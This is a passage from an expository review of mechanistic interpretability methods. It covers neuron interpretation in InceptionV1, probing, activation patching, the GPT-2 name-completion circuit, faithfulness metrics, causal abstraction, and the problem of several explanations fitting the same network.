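InceptionV1 also supplied the best-known evidence that neurons are the wrong parts to study. One neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues concluded from the visualisation that it was responding to these separate things, "not some subtle shared feature". Their other example was a circuit in which a neuron in one layer detects cars from wheels at the bottom of a patch and windows at the top. In the next layer, the car feature seemed to spread across several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition and proposed that it lets the network use fewer neurons, with little interference because cars and dogs seldom appear together.

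Cammarata, one of the original researchers, withdrew both readings in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire. He argues that the first neuron tracks a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, and that the neurons in the circuit group cars and dogs by pose. Superposition would also require something later in the network to recover the car from the combination of neurons that represents it, and he reports that nothing uses that combination. The team never showed another such circuit, and he knows of no other published example.

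These two examples helped persuade much of the field, including Cammarata himself, to stop studying neurons directly. Yet both relied on people saying what was in a picture. A visualisation with whiskers, fur and shiny metal contains two things if one names the objects and possibly one if one names the shapes, and one can't tell from the picture which the neuron responds to. Testing the neuron on drawings of plain V shapes, with no fur or metal, would have helped to show which, and the team was already testing its curve detectors with drawings. The researchers could also have checked the circuit by using the model's weights, all of which they had, to look for neurons in a later layer that separated the features again. *Zoom In* explained how a later layer could do this but did not identify any neurons that did.

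The new readings need testing too. Almost any two photographs share some property, and someone who looks for one after the fact will usually find it. Cammarata's general explanation for mixed neurons makes finding a link even easier, because it allows a neuron that starts with one subject to add neighbouring ones. That explanation needs to rule out some mixtures, for example by predicting early in training which subjects a neuron will add later. Cammarata does follow neurons through training, which is more informative than studying only the final picture. His strongest point is about the absence of later neurons that use the car feature, because other researchers can check it in the weights without agreeing on what any image shows.

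The dispute also affects how to interpret Gorton's results. She thought it natural to suspect that the double curve neuron was a case of superposition. But the neuron might equally have two related functions, and an autoencoder could split it the same way in either case.

### A more legible InceptionV1

When the OpenAI team first studied InceptionV1, it found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. Cammarata now blames this on weak interpretability tools and an architecture that made the later layers learn badly. He retrained the network with newer architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He judges 99 to 100% of the new version's last-layer neurons to be easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. The smaller ones have coarser neurons, such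 as a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones have separate neurons for specific cars. He describes the retrained model as the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands.

This is better evidence about networks in general use than the curve detectors are, for two reasons. The figure covers a whole layer, so nobody could have picked out the easy neurons, and engineers made the architectural changes as ordinary improvements, not for interpretability. It doesn't show that the original InceptionV1 can be explained, though Cammarata thinks that network was never as tangled as it looked. His similar claims about large language models are more controversial.

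The figure's weakness is that it reflects one researcher's judgement that each neuron has a recognisable subject, and the cat and car neuron shows that such judgements can be wrong even after careful study. Other people could test his descriptions by using them to predict the neurons' activations on new photographs. Including some neurons from an untrained network would show how often readers find meaning where there is none. Even a perfect description of what a neuron responds to would not explain how the network computes that response. Explaining that computation for the curve detectors took months of work and a handmade network. An equivalent test here would be to choose a last-layer neuron, such as one for a particular kind of car, set the weights leading up to it by hand from an account of the earlier neurons, and compare the handmade version with the original on photographs.

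## How can one show that the proposed parts do the work?

Rebuilding a circuit by hand, as Olah did for the curve detectors, takes so long that researchers seldom try it on language models. They usually test a proposed mechanism by interfering with the network while it runs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) treat such tests as the last step in reverse engineering a network.

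*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on the history of neuroscience to separate several claims that are easy to confuse, each of which needs its own kind of experiment. A network's activations may contain information that the network never uses. A part may affect the output without having the role that researchers give it. Even a correct list of roles does not show how those roles depend on one another.

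Hu and colleagues also advise researchers to treat their choice of parts as a hypothesis, ask how far a result depends on how they measured it, and check what stays the same when conditions change. In some language models, for example, the algorithm behind a behaviour stayed much the same during training while the components that carried it out changed.

### Information that is present but unused

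Researchers usually find out what information activations contain by training a probe, a small separate model that predicts some property of the input from them. To look for grammatical number, they might record a network's activations on thousands of sentences, label each subject as singular or plural, fit the probe on most of the sentences and test it on the rest. If the probe does better than guessing, the activations contain information about number. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that such work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain.

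Recovering a variable from part of a network with a probe does not show that the network uses that part. Suppose a tiny network turns an input x into three internal numbers, (2x, 0, x), and outputs the sum of the second and third. A probe can recover x perfectly from the first number, although that number has no effect on the output. Something similar happens in trained networks. Hu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Abhilasha Ravichander and others in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require.

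To show that a network uses some information, researchers have to remove or change that information and see whether the network's behaviour changes. Yanai Elazar and colleagues did this with amnesic probing, which removes a property from the activations and measures how much the model's behaviour changes. They found that how easily a probe could read a property was a poor predictor of how much the model depended on it. Even a successful removal doesn't identify which parts supply or use the information, so the next step is to intervene on the parts themselves.

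### Completing a sentence with the right name

The most studied circuit in a language model comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule gives this answer: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

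A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, so the target behaviour is the choice between two names, not how the model works out that a name should come next. Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the average difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name. The correct name had the higher score 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used a stricter measure and found that the model produced exactly the right next word in 79.7% of cases.

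Activation patching is one way to find the parts responsible. For example, suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers save one component's activation on that prompt, then substitute it for the component's normal activation when the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

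Wang and colleagues used a more selective version, path patching, which changes what one component passes to another and leaves its other direct connections alone. They took the replacement activations from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. They worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly affected the choice of name, then for heads that affected those, and so on. They found 26 heads and sorted them into seven classes.

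| Class of heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about a name to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | Register that a name has appeared before, and where |
| Induction heads | Do the same by another route, with help from the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | Turn the name movers away from the repeated name, the subject (S) |
| Name mover heads (3) | Copy the remaining name to the output |
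| Negative name mover heads (2) | Lower the score of the name that the name movers raise |
| Backup name mover heads (8) | Copy the name when researchers disable the name movers |

### Necessity and sufficiency

Two questions about such a circuit are how much performance the model loses without it, and how much the circuit retains without the rest of the model. Let F(M) be the performance of the whole model, F(M∖C) its performance after researchers ablate the circuit C, and F(C) its performance after they ablate everything except C. Then

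necessity = [F(M) − F(M∖C)] / F(M),

sufficiency = F(C) / F(M).

If the intact model scores 4, the model without the circuit scores 1, and the circuit alone scores 3.2, then necessity is 75% and sufficiency is 80%. These formulas are appropriate only if a model with nothing useful left would score about zero. If guessing alone earns some points, researchers should subtract that baseline from each score first.

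Measures of sufficiency and necessity can disagree completely. If a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them, each has a sufficiency of 100% and a necessity of zero. One component in a chain of ten has a sufficiency of zero and a necessity of 100%, because it can't do the task alone but the chain fails if it is removed.

For the name task, Wang and colleagues ablated heads by replacing their outputs with averages over the three-name sentences. Setting outputs to zero had given noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network depend on the usual average. With all other heads ablated and every MLP layer left in place, the circuit's 26 heads reached a logit difference of 3.10, 87% of the full model's 3.56. Researchers usually call this kind of sufficiency score the circuit's faithfulness. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing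 all of them made the task impossible, so these layers do something essential that the account leaves out.

Sufficiency alone would also have favoured a worse circuit. A smaller version, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the model's score, while the full circuit fell short by 0.46. To catch such omissions, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model and compared the results. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the removals should affect both equally. The full circuit did well on random sets of heads and on whole classes, where the smaller one failed. But when the team searched for the most damaging sets, it found some that left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, so something outside the circuit could still do most of the task.

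### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads because an ablation had much less effect than expected. When they disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, as other heads began to copy the name instead. Four of the eight backup heads had already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, but the other four had been doing something different. The team suspected that the backup behavior came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so trains it to work without them.

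A researcher who looked only at the 5% would conclude that the name movers hardly matter, but in the intact model they are the main heads that put the name into the output. Hu and colleagues report later evidence that such self-repair is often partial and varies between inputs, so researchers can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount. One remedy is to record what the later heads do after an ablation, as well as the final output.

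Ablation can also make a part look more important than it is. If experimenters suddenly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song worsens and later recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing disrupts other regions that receive signals from this one, so the immediate effect exaggerates what the region contributes. Similarly, a network may fail after an ablation because its later layers received an activation they could not process properly, rather than because it lost a necessary computation.

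### From mattering to having a role

Saying what a part does commits researchers to more specific predictions than saying only that it matters. If name movers copy whatever name they attend to, their weights should turn the internal representation of a name into a high score for that name. Wang and colleagues simulated this for 1,000 name tokens. The original name was among the five highest-scoring words over 95% of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

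A good test of a part's role must also distinguish that role from plausible alternatives. The duplicate token and induction heads could be passing on which name appears twice ("John") or where that name first appears. An ordinary ablation would remove both kinds of information, so it couldn't show which one matters. Wang and colleagues instead patched in these heads' outputs from other sentences. When only the position differed, performance fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When only the name differed, it fell by less than 8% as much as it did with the S-inhibition patch. The duplicate token and induction heads therefore mostly pass on a position.

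Showing how roles are organised requires interventions on the connections between parts. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in an area in each half of its brain predicts which movement it will make. When experimenters briefly silenced the area in one half, the activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the wait. Each half can evidently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which recordings from either half alone would not have revealed.

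Wang and colleagues made a similar test of the link between S-inhibition heads and name movers. They changed only the information that the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers' queries, which determine which earlier words the name movers draw from. The name movers then attended more to the repeated name and less to the correct one. This supports the claim that the name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads to direct their attention, which ablating either group could not have done.

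The account also implies that if the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. To test this, the team inserted a short sentence about Mary, such as a remark that her day went well, before John hands anything over. The wrong name then got the higher score 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of John instead gave 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. But any network that followed the same rule might make this mistake, whichever heads it used. The rule also doesn't explain why the right name still scores higher in more than three quarters of cases, since discarding every repeated name would leave no name to choose.

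### One circuit, many scores

The 87% figure depends on the details of the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. They then retested the name circuit with small changes to the method. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads, but had ablated whole heads. Ablating connections, which fits that description better, pushed the median score well above 100%. Replacing activations with those from a single three-name sentence, instead of an average over many, tended to lower the score. Ignoring the word positions specified in the circuit also lowered it.

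A score above 100% means that the circuit alone favours the correct name more strongly than the whole model does, presumably because the ablation removed parts that weakened this preference. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) also reports scores above 100%, with a range of 7% to 348% for circuits that handle ambiguous sentences. It makes little sense to read such scores as the share of a behaviour that the circuit explains.

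The score also depends on whether one averages across sentences before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%, whereas calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 75% and 1,000%, which average about 538%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave substantially higher scores. They also found that scores varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matches the model on average but matches it poorly on many individual sentences.

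Some of these choices change what the circuit has to do. Setting a head's output to zero also removes any signal that a name should come next, so a circuit has to include the source of that signal to pass. Replacing the output with its average over other sentences about people supplies that signal, so the circuit can pass without including its source.

Miller and colleagues show the same thing in a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program, which calculates the fraction of characters so far that are x. One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing and makes the connection look unnecessary, while replacing it with zero destroys the information and makes the connection look essential. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to miss part of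 the correct circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once it was defined using the same kind of ablation that the methods used.

Miller and colleagues conclude that nobody can define the best circuit for a set of sentences without also specifying the ablation. The scores still aren't arbitrary, because the claim being tested determines some choices about how to ablate. Someone who claims that certain connections produce a behaviour, for example, should ablate connections. Where the claim leaves a choice open, reporting scores under several methods would show readers how much the scores depend on that choice.

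### Why a successful patch can mislead

Patching has a different weakness, which the tiny network from earlier can illustrate. An input of 1 produces the internal state A = (2, 0, 1), and an input of 0 produces B = (0, 0, 0). The output is the sum of the second and third numbers, so A gives 1 and B gives 0. The second number could affect the output but is always zero, so the output always equals the third number.

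Researchers often patch along a direction instead of replacing a whole activation, because a feature may spread across many neurons. This means moving B along a direction v until it extends as far in that direction as A does:

B′ = B + [(A·v − B·v) / (v·v)] v,

where A·v multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. Suppose a researcher tries v = (1, 1, 0). Then A·v = 2, B·v = 0 and v·v = 2, so B′ = (1, 1, 0). Its output is 1 + 0 = 1, exactly the same as A's, and the patch works equally well for any other pair of inputs. The researcher might conclude that the network stores its input along (1, 1, 0). But A's output comes entirely from the third number, which the patch left at zero. The patch picked up a difference in the first number, which has no effect on the output, and turned it into a change in the second, which normally never varies.

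This is a variant of an example from Makelov, Lange and Nanda's *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which found the same problem in GPT-2 small. They looked for a direction the model uses to distinguish whether the repeated name came first or second, using distributed alignment search, a method that adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. They applied it to an MLP layer that had seemed to contribute little to the name task. Patching along the resulting direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the entire layer, which should transfer at least as much information, increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

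The method can also succeed. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, at a point between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Patching along this direction cut the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference on average. After a similar correction, the cut was still 127.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling the MLP result an illusion. They show that in the original version of the tiny network, even the direction that plainly determines the output fails the correction test, keeping only 20% of its effect. They also note that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component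 can matter without changing the answer, because several components may contribute to the same signal.

Wu and colleagues are right that the correction test cannot serve as a definition of a false result. The comparison with the whole layer is more convincing, and it also works on the tiny network. Copying the first two numbers from A into B as one component gives (2, 0, 0) and an output of 0, so the component does not carry the input to the output. A researcher who finds a promising direction can easily make this check, although a component containing two signals that cancel each other would also fail it.

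The tiny network also never reaches the patched state (1, 1, 0) on any input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often produce such unnatural states. For example, if a network's normal states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

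Grant and colleagues found that three widely used intervention methods push activations outside their normal range. Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect later layers, but others activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use and so seem to confirm a false hypothesis. They reduced the shifts by training the intervention to stay close to natural activations, which they describe as an initial step.

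For reasons like these, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) count a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as only moderate evidence of a mechanistic role. In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, they look for stronger evidence in further tests, including some that check for alternative routes through the network.

### Testing a whole algorithm

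A more demanding approach is to write down a complete algorithm and check whether the network responds to interventions as the algorithm would. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the result at a certain location, and then adds z. The test goes as follows:

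1. Choose a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), and a source input, such as (4, 5, 6).
2. In the algorithm, replace the base's intermediate sum, 1 + 2 = 3, with the source's, 4 + 5 = 9. The algorithm now outputs 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.
3. Run the network on the source and save its activations at the chosen location.
4. Run the network on the base with the saved activations in place, and see whether it also outputs 12.

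This swap, called an interchange intervention, is the same operation as activation patching, but here the algorithm predicts the exact result. If the location stored only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and for every intermediate step in the algorithm.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the general definition. An alignment assigns a separate group of neurons to each variable in the algorithm, specifies which activations stand for which values, and may leave some neurons out. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm satisfies

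τ(network under i) = algorithm under ω(i),

where τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables and ω translates the intervention. In other words, it makes no difference whether one intervenes on the network and then translates the result, or translates the intervention and carries it out in the algorithm. In practice researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

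Their worked example is a network that receives two pairs of shapes and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. With three shapes, there are 81 possible inputs and 6,561 ways to combine a base input with a source input. They set the weights by hand to follow an obvious algorithm, which checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results, and confirmed that every permitted intervention gave the predicted result. Trained networks usually match a proposed algorithm only partially.

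Geiger and colleagues (2021) compared two networks on a hard set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A version of the language model BERT got 88% right and partly followed the proposed logical algorithm. A simpler network got 46% right and showed no sign of following it. This contrast is useful because it shows that not every network passes the check for following the algorithm.

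Wu and colleagues say that a score of 100% makes the algorithm a faithful account of the network's behaviour under the interventions researchers performed. This establishes considerably more than a probe or an ablation can, since it concerns which value a part carries and how later steps use it. The account doesn't cover untested inputs or explain how the neurons in each group compute their value.

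The choice of inputs also matters. An earlier study of BERT, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020), searched for sets of examples on which the model followed the proposed algorithm, and the largest set contained 98. Matches on examples chosen this way give little evidence that the model follows the algorithm on other examples.

Scores below 100% need a comparison with chance. On a true-or-false task, a network could match about half of the predictions by luck, and many swaps should leave the answer unchanged anyway. Researchers can allow for this by reporting separate results for swaps that should change the answer. Using distributed alignment search, Wu and colleagues obtained scores of around 85% on a simple reasoning task in Alpaca, a much larger language model than GPT-2 small, even on kinds of input that the search had not used.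 Testing on new inputs helps detect a direction that fits only the examples used to find it. It doesn't rule out an idle route like the one in the tiny network, which worked for every input. A flexible enough alignment can also make almost any algorithm appear to fit.

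## Could a different explanation fit the same evidence?

A proposed mechanism and a rival can pass tests like these equally well. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions together allow only one set of values for its unknown quantities. Suppose a café's receipts show only the total for one coffee and one cake. However many of these receipts you have, you can't work out the price of the coffee, because they all contain the same information. You could work it out if you also had one receipt for two coffees and a cake.

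Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in a similar sense, meaning that only one explanation meets the criteria researchers use. They observe that papers routinely refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour, as though there could be only one.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could search exhaustively for possible explanations and count them. Their first example had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It learned XOR, a logic function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Explaining the network means identifying the simpler functions it combines, such as AND and OR, and the neurons that compute them.

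Researchers usually either find a circuit and then interpret it, or start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried both. Starting with circuits, they ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to label the neurons with logic functions that matched their activations. Starting with algorithms, they tested two formulas for XOR with interchange interventions. Both got a perfect score, and there were 159 ways to assign their steps to neurons.

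In another of their XOR networks, one circuit has 24 readings. The circuit consists of two neurons in the first hidden layer, two in the second (P and Q) and the output. In half of the readings, the first two neurons compute NAND (true unless both inputs are true) and NOR (true only if both are false). Activations are continuous, so whether Q counts as 1 (true) or 0 (false) depends on a threshold, and two thresholds fit.

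| Inputs | NAND | NOR | P | Q, lower threshold | Q, higher threshold | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one true | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both true | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On one reading, P detects when the two inputs are the same and the output negates P, so Q has no effect. On another, Q already computes XOR by the higher threshold and the output copies Q, so P doesn't affect it. On a third, the output is true when Q is true by the lower threshold and P is false. Each reading matches the network on every input, but they differ on which neurons determine the output. An experimenter could test the first two by changing P while holding Q fixed. The labelling criterion doesn't require this test, since it only compares labels with activations on ordinary inputs.

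Not all of the 24 readings are real rivals. NAND is never 0 when NOR is 1, so two labels for Q that differ only in that case, such as "OR" and "copy of NAND", describe the same behavior on normal inputs. The search that started with algorithms also counted some near-duplicates. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four passed the intervention test on this network, and two of those were ¬(A ∧ B) ∧ (A ∨ B) and ¬((A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B)), where ¬ means "not", ∧ "and" and ∨ "or". Swapping the names of 0 and 1 at the intermediate steps turns one into the other. The raw totals therefore exaggerate the disagreement, but the intervention test still did not reduce the 56 formulas to one.

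The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the other search. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

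XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few ways to test an explanation, and richer behaviour might rule out more rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but they think someone would have to show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Where the surplus comes from

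*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a general definition of the problem. It treats an explanation e as a simplified model that answers questions about a network, such as what the network would output if someone changed a certain activation. The explanation's error is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one of the admissible candidates has the lowest error, apart from differences that researchers have agreed to ignore. Interchange intervention accuracy fits this scheme. The questions are swaps, D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and the accuracy is 1 − L(e).

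Under this definition, identifiability depends on which questions researchers ask and which explanations they allow. If some explanation answers every question exactly, dropping questions cannot reduce the number of exact explanations and may increase it.

*Dead Salmons* distinguishes two causes of non-identifiability. Underspecification, where many models fit the same observations, mainly affects probes and sparse autoencoders. Researchers can reduce it by allowing only simpler explanations. In overdetermination, the network itself contains several routes that are each enough to produce the behaviour, like GPT-2's name movers and their backups. Two circuits could then each pass a test of sufficiency while leaving out a route that the other includes. Simplicity is a poor guide here because the true explanation has to include both routes. Researchers need interventions that show which route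 is active and when.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

The dead salmon in the title comes from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A common type of analysis at the time found places in its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. A scan measures many places at once, and the usual statistical threshold lets about one in twenty unrelated places pass by chance. Testing 1,000 such places would produce about 50 false discoveries unless researchers made the threshold stricter to allow for the number of tests.

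For interpretability, the counterpart of the dead fish is a network with random weights. *Dead Salmons* fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Many summary measures of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would deal with the correlations but not necessarily with the probe's result, because the activations may really contain information that distinguishes positive from negative reviews. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn to tell "awful" from "wonderful" even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

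Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied them to transformers with random weights. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that features from the random and trained models got similar average interpretability scores in several settings. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that the features reflect something the model learned. This weakens Rabiza's language case to the extent that it relies on interpretability judgments from people and a language model.

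Findings about trained networks can still be true despite these results, but the right baseline is often a random network rather than chance. If a probe gets 80% right on a trained network and 75% on a random one, and guessing would get 50%, training accounts for only 5 of the 30 percentage points above chance.

*Dead Salmons* describes several versions of this control. Researchers can randomise all the weights, reset a single block of layers, or use a checkpoint saved partway through training, depending on what they want to rule out. Some controls take no more compute than running the model once. With B randomised versions, the smallest p-value the test can give is 1/(B + 1), so 20 versions are enough to make a p-value below 0.05 possible.

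But *Dead Salmons* calls passing such a test a low bar. Passing shows that a finding depends on what the network learned, without ruling out other explanations. The XOR networks had learned their task perfectly, and many explanations still fit them.

### Can any algorithm be found in any network?

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated, then under certain assumptions every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. In that case, interchange interventions, which were supposed to be a stricter test than probes, cannot rule out any algorithm for the task.

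The proof mainly assumes that each layer gives every possible input its own pattern of activations. A complicated translation can then identify the input from the pattern, calculate the algorithm's intermediate value for that input, and, after the swap, choose a pattern that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The translation therefore does all of the algorithm's computation itself. The proof also assumes that a suitable pattern exists for every output, and that there are enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

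Sutter and colleagues then trained such translations, using a reversible neural network as the map. Their language task was the one with Mary and John, and the algorithm's only internal variable recorded the order of the two names. On Pythia, a family of open language models, the map scored perfectly even when the models had random weights. It also fitted the algorithm to small trained models that could not do the task. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. The scores of linear maps followed the model's own performance more closely.

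The complicated maps worked on new sentences, so an ordinary test on held-out examples would not have exposed them. They failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, so a stricter test of generalisation can catch some empty explanations. The maps also did not fit every algorithm in practice. In a task about comparing pairs of objects, one of three stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, which the researchers attribute to a map that was too small.

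The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem decades ago, when they argued that on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a permitted class of translations. To apply their definition, one translates the network's variables into new ones using a map from that class, then groups the new variables to match the algorithm's. They think the choice of class should depend on what we want explanations for, and they emphasise generalisation and prediction.

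Allowing only a narrow class of maps between a network and an algorithm can still be useful. In one network that had learned to compare two pairs of objects, researchers could not match the expected algorithm to groups of whole neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that rotating the axes of one layer's activations was enough to reveal it. Much interpretability research assumes that these maps should be linear, partly because later layers can easily read information stored that way. But some small networks that repeat sequences of symbols store each symbol's place in the sequence by the size of an activation pattern instead of its direction, which a linear map would miss. Researchers who allow every map to avoid this problem will find mechanisms that aren't there.

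Even linear maps can be too permissive. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build a false feature from two unrelated directions in a model's activations. One direction separates the inputs into two classes, and the other changes the output. A linear map can join them, so that swapping a value along the first also moves the activations along the second. The paper proves that this is always possible if the classes are far enough apart relative to their spread, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

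They demonstrated this with an ungrammatical rule in which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". A map only slightly more flexible than a rotation made it look as though a Pythia model used the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural verbs. This rule is a good control because nobody would seriously propose it as the model's mechanism. If an alignment method can find a nonsensical rule in a model, its success with a sensible rule isn't enough to support that rule.

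Researchers might well believe the other case. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one, while adding 18 and 11 does not. If a model stores whether to carry, copying that value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a value in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of these sums right. The more flexible map found directions that seemed to control the carry.

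But when the researchers removed the two-dimensional space containing those directions, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional spaces left it at 99.12% on average. If the removal had stopped the model from carrying, it would have got far more sums wrong, unless other parts of the model compensated, which the researchers acknowledge is possible. They also linked the same carry signal to changes in the answer by amounts other than ten, which suggests that the map was supplying the link.

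Their most informative check was to move activations within the space and record how the output changed. With a genuine feature for singular and plural subjects, the model's normal activations lay in the regions that produced the matching outputs. With the false features, one direction separated the normal activations, but a perpendicular one changed the output. This fault differs from the one in the tiny network that Makelov and colleagues described, where the patch activated a normally idle route. Here both directions may be active in normal use, but for unrelated purposes.

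### The dispute over group multiplication

Rival explanations have already arisen in a dispute about small networks that learned to multiply in a group. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The possible shuffles of a pack of cards form a group, for example, and multiplying two shuffles means doing one after the other. Given two operations a and b, the network has to name the single operation that has the same effect as doing both in sequence.

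In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed that these networks turn each operation into a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiply the matrices. Each candidate answer c then gets the score

tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹),

where ρ(a) is the matrix for a, ρ(c)⁻¹ is the matrix that undoes c, and tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The score is highest when c is the right answer. A year later, Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued for a different algorithm, based on sets of operations called cosets. For shuffles, one such set contains every shuffle that moves the top card to third place. On this account, the network works out which cosets the answer belongs to and uses them to identify it.

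The two accounts are hard to tell apart, as shuffles of three cards show. If each matrix records where a shuffle sends each card, the score above equals the number of cards that c sends to the same place as a and b together, so it is 3 for the right answer and either 1 or 0 for the others. A network that used cosets instead would work out where each card ends up and give one point to every shuffle that sends that card there. The totals would be exactly the same, so no experiment that measures only the scores could distinguish the algorithms. In this simple case, even their steps are closely related.

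Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) cite the dispute as a warning in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, since both accounts had passed peer review and seemed credible. It took a third paper, by Wilson Wu and colleagues in 2024, to bring them under one framework. According to Lan and colleagues, both accounts were partly correct, but differences in method had prevented a direct comparison.

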